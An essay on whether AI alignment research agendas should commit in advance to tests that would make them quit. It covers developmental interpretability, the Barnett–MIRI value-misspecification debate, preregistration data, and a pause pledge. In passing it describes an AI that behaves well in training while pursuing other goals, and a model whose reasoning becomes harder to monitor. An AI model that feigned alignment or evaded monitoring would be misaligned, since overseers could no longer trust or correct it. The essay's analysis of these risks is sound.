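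The researchers moved in the direction she suggested. In the AXRP podcast episode *38.2* (2024), Hoogland described developmental interpretability as one sub-field of a wider agenda that applies SLT to alignment. *Patterning* (2026) uses λ instead to work out which of several equally accurate solutions a learner will prefer and how the training data affect the structure that forms. In June 2026, Hoogland and two of his co-authors on the July post helped found Resolution, a larger organisation that also includes former members of a UK government alignment team. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), Coefficient Giving agreed to fund it a month later. The grant pays for rigorous alignment research in general, so it isn't evidence that networks learn in phase transitions.

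Researchers also haven't settled whether λ gives them information that simpler measurements don't. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* points out that any estimate of λ near a trained network is a function of how steeply the loss rises in each direction, plus corrections. The only way to find out whether the corrections matter is to compute both the estimate and the simpler function. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still lists among the agenda's questions whether capabilities develop as phase transitions at all.

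### Barnett's charge against MIRI

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building. The genie throws her out, because the wish left out everything else the wisher cared about. MIRI's researchers told stories like this for years to explain why a powerful AI might do terrible things when given an innocent-sounding goal.

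By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. In Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he argued that this should make MIRI's researchers think alignment somewhat easier than they used to. His argument depends on distinguishing three achievements:

- *Understanding* human values means that an AI knows what people care about, though it might lie about it or stay silent.
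- *Specifying* them means that people have a usable function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
- *Caring* about them means that an AI acts to promote them.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected the problem to be getting an AI to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them. He said that MIRI had expected specifying those values to be a separate difficulty, and that GPT-4 had come close to doing so. His reason was that anyone could ask the model whether an outcome was good and get a reasonable answer.

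### What Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares replied

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what humans would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting human values into an AI's preferences, and that a model that could predict human judgements had made progress only on the easy part. The complexity of wishes mattered, he argued, because a lot of information had to get into the preferences correctly.

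Rob Bensinger expected caring to be harder. He argued that training will correct an AI's false beliefs about chemistry because they make it fail at chemistry. An AI with the wrong goals can be just as good at chemistry, so nothing comparable pushes its goals towards the right ones. Another commenter objected that developers choose what training rewards, so they can penalise bad behaviour as easily as bad chemistry. Bensinger replied that an AI with some unrelated goal could behave well in training because it had worked out what its programmers wanted.

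Nate Soares also doubted that GPT-4 had solved the hard part of specifying values, which he thought was finding an objective that stays good when a powerful system pursues it as far as it can. He thought that answering moral dilemmas as well as a human does not achieve this.

For example, suppose a model rates outcomes well but gives its highest score to one disastrous plan in every 10,000. Someone who asks it about a single plan will almost never notice the error. An AI that searches a million plans for the highest score will find about 100 of these disastrous plans, and if no good plan scores as high, it will choose one of them.

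Barnett's strongest evidence concerns timing. One commenter told Yudkowsky that he had clearly expected AIs to grasp human concepts only after they became superintelligent, or very slightly before. That would have been too late for anyone to use this understanding to build a safe AI, but AIs acquired it years earlier than expected. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language ability so soon, and said this changed some of their views about AI, but he asked how it would help.

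The commenter suggested making AI systems reason in text that people could read, which is the idea behind chain-of-thought monitoring. Bensinger asked whether that solved a major part of the problem or was only a promising research direction. This was a better question than who had said what in 2008, which took up most of the discussion.

### What the older texts contain

MIRI's writings support its researchers' claim that they distinguished between understanding human values and caring about them before GPT-4. Bensinger's 2013 essay was titled *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. In the abstract of his 2016 paper on value learning, Soares wrote that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

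The same texts also support Barnett. In the 2016 paper, Soares wrote that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". Here he assumes the model already exists, and the difficulty he describes is getting the preferences out. Bensinger's essay is partly about a programmer who doesn't fully understand human values and writes them down wrongly, and the AI then faithfully pursues the mistake. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky illustrated why alignment is hard with a fable about programmers who specify the wrong goal. Soares went further in a talk the following year. He drew one arrow for choosing an AI's objective and another for getting the AI to pursue it, and treated both as work to be done.

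A page on Arbital, a website that hosted many of MIRI's explanations, is harder to interpret. It describes an ideal function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return its true value "in all its glory", and says that such a function would probably solve the whole problem. Barnett read this as proof that MIRI considered specifying values a central difficulty. But GPT-4 gives short answers to questions in English, at roughly the level of an ordinary person, which is nothing like what that function would do.

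The timing claim rests partly on an exchange from 2010. Someone wrote on LessWrong that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." This suggests that he expected real language understanding to come shortly before superintelligence but, as Bensinger pointed out, it doesn't show that he thought such understanding would solve much of alignment.

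Yudkowsky went too far when he wrote that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about preferences, because its researchers did treat specifying values as a separate difficulty, though they usually considered it the smaller one. Soares put it at less than a fifth of the problem, so more than four-fifths would remain even if GPT-4 had solved it completely. Wentworth, who took MIRI's side, thought that its researchers in 2016 would have accepted his summary of their views, but he added that none of them had ever explained those views particularly clearly.

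### Later rounds

The argument continued with little progress toward agreement. Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* explaining what the essay was about. One reviewer of Barnett's post found the note implausible because he read the essay as a parable about AI, not just a point about how much information human values contain. He thought many people, himself included, had believed in 2007 that nobody could safely extract even approximate human values into a convenient form, and had since changed their minds without noticing.

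A year later, Barnett stood by the post but regretted its careless wording, and he restated his main point. He now said that people on LessWrong around 2015 had expected an AI to follow a flawed goal rigidly and literally, whereas language models usually act on what their users intend. He acknowledged that this was not identical to his original argument. The new argument is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on what counts as a value function. But it is also a claim about a whole community, so MIRI's researchers can more easily say that it doesn't apply to them.

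In November 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for offering too little evidence for its title. By then the main dispute had moved from what MIRI used to believe to what could count as evidence against its current view. Barnett had complained before that MIRI's researchers rarely make new predictions about what will happen before a catastrophe. A defender of MIRI answered that if optimists and pessimists predict the same events until then, the optimists' theory is just as hard to test. That is fair, but it also means neither side can claim support from how today's models behave.

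### Verdicts on the six questions

| Question | Developmental stages | MIRI's reply to Barnett |
|---|---|---|
| Was the reading on record beforehand? | Mostly | Yes for understanding versus caring; no for the claim that specifying was never a separate concern |
| What does it now forbid? | Something, but with no threshold | Very little before superintelligence |
| Can anyone test it separately? | Yes | The history, yes; whether today's models care, cannot be told |
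| Did confidence fall? | It rose overall; the effect of the slow transitions cannot be told | A little on this point, but not overall |
| Would the researcher allow a rival the same move? | Cannot be told | Cannot be told |
| Who decided? | The agenda's own researchers | The people whose arguments were in dispute |

Timaeus can reasonably say that its reading rules out some results. A stage in which both loss and λ fell would not be a Bayesian transition of the kind its researcher described in 2023, and neither would a boundary that disappeared when someone repeated the measurement. But the group has never said how many such results would make it abandon the agenda. If a stage can be slow, invisible in the loss and, like the fifth one, of unknown content, critics need a limit on how many of these exceptions the reading allows.

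The group could have taken the slow transitions seriously and still become more confident, because they came with good news. Suppose a researcher gives the agenda a 50% chance of being sound. She finds stages, which are twice as likely if the agenda is sound as if it isn't, and her confidence rises to 67%. She then learns that the stages can be slow, which is only two-thirds as likely if the agenda is sound, and her confidence falls to 57%, still higher than where she started. The group published no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether it reasoned this way.

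The people who proposed the agenda also judged it. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), the paper behind the February results, credits one of them, Daniel Murfet, in its contribution statement with the idea of dividing training into stages by this method. Hoogland led the experiments on the regression model. Kosoy's review comes closest to an outside assessment, and she liked the agenda but doubted its central hypothesis.

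On balance, the renaming looks like a legitimate reinterpretation of a claim about how networks learn. But it does not support the argument that transitions matter for safety because they are sudden, and anyone who still relies on that argument needs to show which transitions are fast.

MIRI's case is harder to judge because it involves both a claim about history and a claim about AI. The distinction between an AI understanding human values and caring about them was in print years before GPT-4, so repeating it in 2023 was not a change of position. The broader claim that specifying values was never a separate concern is a reinterpretation that the older texts contradict.

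MIRI's view of AI rules out very little that anyone could observe soon, but that was already true in 2016. One sympathetic commenter said he would change his mind if developers could make a language model that nobody could jailbreak, without relying on extra filters. MIRI's researchers said less about what would change theirs. There is also no agreed test of whether a model cares about anything. When one commenter asked how people could be so sure that current models only predict human preferences, those who replied pointed to what GPT-4 lacks compared with a human brain, and no one proposed an experiment.

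Yudkowsky called the central role of language models a small update in favour of success, because an AI's thinking might end up centred on sentences that people can read. But he thought the rise of deep learning was a much larger update the other way, because its workings are so opaque. It is unknown whether he would let an opponent weigh evidence this way. In a published chat with Ngo, he did concede that GPT-3 was some evidence for a rival view, because its proponent had made something like an advance prediction.

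### The price of having no trigger

By that standard, an advance commitment from either side would have been very useful. Suppose MIRI had written in 2010 that it would consider specifying values much easier than it had thought if a program matched ordinary people's judgements on 90% of 500 unseen moral dilemmas before AI could do original science. Somebody could have run that test on GPT-4 in an afternoon. If MIRI had instead written that no such test would count, because a function has to hold up under a powerful optimiser, Barnett would have had no case, and critics could have objected in 2010 that this standard was impossible to check.

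Without either statement, the participants had to reconstruct MIRI's expectations from parables, talks and a brief reply to a comment. Yudkowsky relied on his memory of what he had meant, which nobody else can examine, while Barnett relied on what Yudkowsky had written, which was often a simplified story for beginners. One reviewer thought that the discussion had essentially failed to make progress and partly blamed Barnett's confrontational tone, but a more polite critic would also have had no agreed threshold to point to.

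Barnett tried to get a prediction from Soares by offering to bet on how well AI systems would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. He asked Soares to name something in this area that humans could do and models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares replied that he did not expect the next generation of models, if trained only on text from before 1990, to reinvent certain ideas about how to give a superintelligence a goal indirectly, such as having it do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He warned that the test was only tangentially related to their disagreement, so he would change his view only slightly if the models succeeded, and Barnett would get almost no evidence from a failure.

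Another participant in the wider debate suggested a more practical trigger, a robot that some time between 2024 and 2029 cleans rooms as its owner intends, breaks no vases and lets people switch it off. He thought such a robot would show that a substantial part of the old problem had been solved, but doubted that everyone on LessWrong would agree. People there could still say now whether they would accept that conclusion.

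## Whether stricter commitments would be kept, and whether they should be

Even if MIRI and its critics had agreed on a test in 2010, they might still have ignored the result. Alignment has no good sample of strict commitments to study, so the nearest evidence comes from psychologists and medical researchers, who often write down what they will do before they see their data.

### How often researchers follow their own plans

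Most preregistered studies depart from their plans, as Rubin's figures showed, and the published articles often leave the changes out. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (*Comparing dream to reality*, 2021) checked the articles that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. They could compare 27 studies with their plans. Two showed no departures, and one disclosed all of its departures. The other 24 had at least one change that the article did not fully disclose, usually in the number of participants, the rules for excluding them or the statistical analysis.

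Many of these changes were probably harmless. When Claesen and colleagues wrote to the researchers, some explained that reviewers had asked for a different analysis. Others had left out steps they thought too obvious to mention, such as removing duplicate entries from the same internet address. One team disclosed that it had planned to test 80 children but tested 81 by mistake.

Claesen and colleagues examined some of the first preregistered studies in psychology. They excluded seven plans that lacked basic details such as a sample size or a planned analysis, and they gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt. A vague promise to leave an agenda would similarly protect a researcher, because nobody could show that she had broken it. They also cite a later review of gambling research in which plans became more specific and researchers followed them better between 2017 and 2020, although 65%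 of the studies still contained undisclosed changes.

Medical researchers work under stricter rules. Before a clinical trial starts, they have to publicly register its outcomes, the measurements that will show whether the treatment works. If they could swap outcomes after seeing the data, they could pick whichever made the treatment look best.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that appeared in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. The trial teams had correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes, the ones that matter most, and 55% of their secondary outcomes. They had also added 365 outcomes without disclosing that these were new. Goldacre and colleagues counted a change as correct if the team declared it, so the results depend on whether teams disclosed their changes as well as whether they made any. By that standard, 58 of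 the 67 trials needed a correction.

The higher figure for primary outcomes is mildly encouraging, because a promise to leave an agenda is, like a primary outcome, a single prominent commitment. Publishing the full plan may help too. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 86% of trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, and their authors correctly reported 96% of primary outcomes. In the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*, no trials had such a protocol, and the share of primary outcomes correctly reported was 25% and 44%. But those two journals published only eight of the trials, and the pattern does not hold for secondary outcomes. When a trial had no such protocol, Goldacre and colleagues had to rely on its registry entry, which may have been less careful than the real plan.

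They sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, rejected every letter. In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report that 20 of the trial teams replied, and that nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Some researchers thought they could set outcomes after the trial had begun, as long as they had not yet seen the results. Others cited a protocol that wasn't public, or argued that the changes didn't matter because the main finding would be the same. One team mentioned that its 13 authors and 44 collaborators had spent almost a decade on the work. Goldacre and colleagues weren't neutral, since they were classifying replies to their own criticism, but they published the correspondence for anyone to check.

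These researchers only had to follow a plan for a single study or say why they hadn't. Leaving an agenda is a much bigger sacrifice, so researchers would probably break a promise to do so more often if nobody was checking. But such a promise is much easier to check. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours to assess each trial, whereas anyone could find out in a few minutes whether eight people had changed jobs.

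### A test that both sides agreed to in advance

Rival theorists can also agree on a test and let outsiders run it. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test of two theories of how the brain produces experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when their brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Integrated information theory (IIT) equates consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain.

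Supporters of both theories helped set the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing. People with no stake in either theory then collected and analysed the data. Researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 participants as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each.

Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. None of the 655 electrodes there in the planned analysis recorded both bursts. Ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain did, so the method could detect the pattern. IIT's supporters predicted that certain areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the picture. The synchrony was brief and occurred at lower frequencies than they had predicted. Both theories passed some of the other tests. For example, researchers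 could tell from either the front or the back of the brain whether someone was looking at a face or an object.

Neither side gave up its theory. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had run such collaborations himself, had warned the project's leaders to expect this. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that he told them that when scientists meet an inconvenient result, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they invent ways to accommodate it. At the announcement of the results, Melanie Boly, a supporter of IIT, said they supported the theory's overall claim. She thought limited sampling might explain the missing synchrony. Stanislas Dehaene, the main developer of workspace theory, suspected that participants' minds had wandered, so they were no longer conscious of the picture when it vanished.

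Boly's explanation has some merit, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for her theory's prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. IIT's supporters have also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies, which is testable. Dehaene's explanation is harder to assess. Information about the picture did not reappear in the prefrontal cortex even when participants were searching for a particular face or object, which gave them a reason to pay attention. But nobody had asked them to notice when a picture vanished, so their minds could still have wandered by then.

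Neither theorist had promised to abandon a theory, so neither broke a promise. Ferrante and colleagues had acknowledged that the theorists could revise their claims about the brain and keep the mathematical or computational core. They also declined to give a verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence. The agreement gave the two sides a shared record of which predictions had failed, so they could argue about the reasons.

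The theorists also agreed to further tests. Giulio Tononi, who developed IIT, co-wrote *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which describes experiments on monkeys and mice with thresholds for the evidence set in advance. This is roughly what Lakatos asked of people who stay with a programme in trouble.

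At the same event in 2023, the neuroscientist Christof Koch conceded a 25-year-old bet to the philosopher David Chalmers. Koch had bet that scientists would by then have identified the brain activity that corresponds to consciousness. His bet had a trigger, a date and a penalty, and he honoured it on stage in front of his colleagues. But he only had to admit that he had been wrong. He still works on the problem and also co-wrote the new protocol. A bet that required him to leave consciousness research would have been much harder to honour.

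### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had committed to a much larger sacrifice in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which pledged to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for its models. It dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that, under the new terms, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if less careful ones carried on.

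Anthropic revised the pledge openly by publishing the new terms. But the company already had competitors when it made the pledge, so critics can fairly ask why it did not include the exception from the start. The case also shows that a commitment is weak when the people who made it can rewrite it and risk little more than criticism.

The value of a researcher's promise depends much less on what rivals do than the value of a company's promise does. If the eight members of the hypothetical chain-of-thought group stopped studying written reasoning, no competitor would gain a dangerous lead, so they couldn't use Anthropic's argument to justify continuing. They would also give up much less than a company that paused its main business. But the public may rely on a company's pledge for its own safety, whereas a research group that breaks its word mostly wastes its own time and a funder's money.

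### When a plan stops binding

Even if the group could be made to keep its promise, the question remains whether it should, if by June 2028 its members sincerely think the agenda is sound.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka described the difficulty in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She would be paid for the intention alone, before the time comes to drink, and she is free to change her mind. By tomorrow afternoon, drinking won't affect whether she gets the money, so she will have no reason to drink. She knows this tonight, so it is hard to see how she can sincerely intend to do it.

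A researcher who makes a commitment in 2026 is in a similar position if its main benefit is that people immediately take her more seriously. By 2028 she has already had that benefit, so it gives her no reason to leave an agenda she now believes in. A penalty for staying does give her a reason, because she can still avoid it. Her promise to other people also gives her a reason, whereas Kavka's drinker only formed an intention. If a funder chose her group over another because of the promise, she owes that funder something. But the funder could release her, and might well want to if the agenda now looked sound.

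Michael Bratman, another philosopher, gave a more practical account of what plans are for. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* summarises his view that people have limited time to think, so they settle some questions in advance and then ignore options that clash with the plan. They can still reopen a question if they learn something new, get a new option or come to want different things. In Cariani's example, someone has booked a trip to New York to see a musical, and then a favourite artist announces a concert near home. It may be sensible to reconsider the trip, though they may still decide to go.

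By this standard, the group would have reason to reconsider if someone discovered that the grading model was faulty, since the members had assumed it was accurate. Low scores alone would not be a reason, because the group had planned for them. Reluctance to leave is harder to classify. In a later discussion of Kavka's puzzle, Bratman suggested asking whether a person would eventually be glad to have stuck to her plan. People are usually glad to have resisted a passing temptation, but not to have drunk the toxin for nothing. A researcher who mainly dreads telling her students may be glad two years later that she left, but one who left despite finding a real fault in the test probably won't be.

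Deciding whether to reopen a question also has to take little effort. Cariani points out that if it takes as much effort as answering the question, the plan has saved none. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when some alternative looks valuable enough on a measure that takes almost no effort to check. The group could apply this by listing in its original commitment the few quick checks that would reopen the decision. For instance, an outsider could compare the grading model's marks with those of human readers on 20 of the 200 problems. Members would have to leave before considering any other argument for staying, however clever.

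A researcher can have a good reason to stay with an agenda and still be wrong to trust it. Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, discusses a pilot who correctly calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Paris, then notices that the plane is flying high enough for a lack of oxygen to impair judgement. A pilot in that state might feel equally sure of a wrong answer. Similarly, a researcher who has spent years on an agenda may find a real fault in a test but be unable to tell, on their own, that it isn't an excuse. Someone whose job doesn't depend on the answer is in a better position to check.

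Horowitz also reports the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield's suggestion that the best plan to make can differ from the best plan to follow. A person who always runs late might plan to leave the house at 10:00 to be out by 10:30. A research group that expects to spend six months arguing about its test scores could likewise schedule the test six months early. This works only as long as its members don't start counting on the extra time.

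### The price of leaving a sound agenda

If the pilot in Horowitz's example diverts to another airport, the flight is late for no reason. An advance commitment can go wrong in the same way if its trigger fires for an agenda that would have succeeded. How often this happens depends on how well the trigger separates sound agendas from unsound ones.

Suppose 100 groups each work on a different agenda, and 30 of the agendas are sound. A sharp trigger fires for 80% of unsound agendas and 20% of sound ones, which is 56 unsound agendas and 6 sound ones. An agenda that trips it therefore has a 6/62, or about 10%, chance of being sound. A blunt trigger fires for 60% of unsound agendas and 40% of sound ones, which is 42 unsound agendas and 12 sound ones. An agenda that trips it still has a 12/54, or about 22%, chance of being sound.

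Whether 22% is low enough to justify leaving depends on what the researchers would do next. Suppose a group on a sound agenda has a 75% chance of a breakthrough over the next two years, a group on an unsound one has no chance, and a group that leaves has a 15% chance on whatever it does instead. Staying is then better if the agenda has more than a 20% chance of being sound. A group that trips the sharp trigger should leave, but one that trips the blunt trigger should stay, because its chance of a breakthrough is about 17% if it stays and 15% if it leaves.

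| Rule that all 100 groups follow | Groups that leave | Sound agendas abandoned | Average chance of a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay whatever happens | 0 | 0 | 22.5% |
| Leave if a blunt trigger fires | 54 | 12 | 21.6% |
| Leave only if two independent blunt triggers both fire | 30 | about 5 | 23.4% |
| Leave if a sharp trigger fires | 62 | 6 | 27.3% |

If every group kept a promise based on the blunt trigger, the field would do slightly worse than if nobody had made one. A sharp trigger would be a clear improvement. Two blunt tests are better than one only if they are independent, and tests that rely on the same grading model are not independent.

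The result depends on the assumed chance of a breakthrough if the group leaves. If that chance were 25%, the group should leave after tripping either trigger, and should have left even before the test. The calculation also omits the damage to the field when the only people who understand an agenda all leave at once.

Nobody knows the real firing rates for any trigger in alignment research. A trigger that rests on insecure auxiliary assumptions, as most are in a young field, is likely to distinguish poorly between good and bad agendas. The consciousness experiments had a related problem. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that their more important lesson is about the measurements, partly because other theories share some of the predictions that Ferrante and colleagues tested. If a shared prediction fails, the failure can't show which of the theories is worst.

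### What each remedy would fix

An outside judge prevents researchers from evaluating their own work. The best evidence for this comes from registered reports, a format in which other scientists review a study's plan before the data are collected. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the results. *Preregistration in practice* cites a comparison in which 44% of registered reports in psychology had positive results, compared with 96% of papers without preregistration. Researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap, but it seems very unlikely that psychologists' hypotheses are normally right 96% of the time.

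A judge also needs some power to enforce its findings. Goldacre and colleagues knew of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies they identified, and the journals still rejected most of their letters. The judge needs a rule for combining conflicting results as well. Ferrante and colleagues had no formal rule and called for one. Another group testing theories of consciousness has agreed on a Bayesian method beforehand, described in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*. None of this would help if the trigger could not distinguish sound agendas from failing ones, because even an impartial judge would then reject sound agendas.

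Funders can deal with commitments that researchers silently drop by making the test a milestone in the grant agreement, which gives someone a reason to ask what happened to it. The Templeton World Charity Foundation went further and paid for tests of rival consciousness theories, so it did not need any one theory to win. The milestone should be to run the test and publish the result, because if the money depended on passing, groups would choose tests they could hardly fail.

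An exit grant, like the bridging grant in the earlier example, makes leaving less damaging to a researcher's career. It would not change the mind of a founder who sincerely thinks the scores were a fluke. If the funder paid it only when the trigger fired, a group that was tired of its agenda would have a reason to fail the test on purpose. It would be safer to guarantee everyone the same period of pay once they had run the test, whether they stayed or left.

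Of these remedies, only a duty to explain directly reduces the number of sound agendas that groups abandon. A group whose trigger fired could keep working on its agenda, but by a set date it would have to publish the scores, its estimate of the agenda's chances before and after the test, and the next result that would count against the agenda. Claesen and colleagues likewise want researchers to disclose and explain any departure from a preregistered plan.

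Even when a group has a duty to explain a broken commitment, clever people can explain almost anything, and people often give no explanation at all. In the trials that Goldacre and colleagues checked, researchers declared only about 14% of the outcomes they had added. A missing explanation would be easier to spot if the group had promised to publish it in a set place on a set date, but someone would still have to check.

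For most alignment agendas, a duty to explain after a failed test seems better than a duty to leave the agenda, provided that an outsider runs the test. A duty to leave makes sense for a group that has checked its measure carefully enough to have something close to the sharp trigger. Other groups could promise to explain after the first failure and leave after a second, independent one.

### Agendas that rely on readable reasoning

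These remedies could already be applied to one case. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, a setback for any agenda that depends on reading it. No group seems to have promised to abandon its agenda if this happened, so nobody has broken a commitment by continuing.

Suppose a group had promised to leave as soon as a leading developer reported such a change. OpenAI's report would have set off this trigger, and it is credible, since OpenAI has no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own model. But the trigger would have been blunt, because monitoring could be harder on Astra and still catch most dangerous plans, other developers might keep their models' reasoning readable, and OpenAI might find a way to reverse the change. If the figures for the blunt trigger are roughly right, everyone who left because of this one report would be making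 a small mistake.

An outside judge could measure how much of the reasoning in Astra and its rivals people can still follow. The judge would need the full written reasoning, which the developers control, so a funder might have to negotiate access before setting a milestone. Exit grants would matter most to independent researchers whose tools work only on text. Projects that need a complete record of a model's reasoning are at much greater risk than those that need only enough text to reveal a harmful plan. In the meantime, each group could explain which of its projects are of each kind.

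Leaving could also make the agenda fail. Horowitz gives the example of buying whichever salamander her friend already believes she has bought, so any confident belief about it comes true. Developers decide how to build and train their models, and they may care less about keeping their models' reasoning readable if nobody outside is trying to read it. That is a reason for a few people to keep measuring, but not for every group to continue as before. If a group's tools fail on Astra and then fail an independent test on another developer's model, the group should leave.
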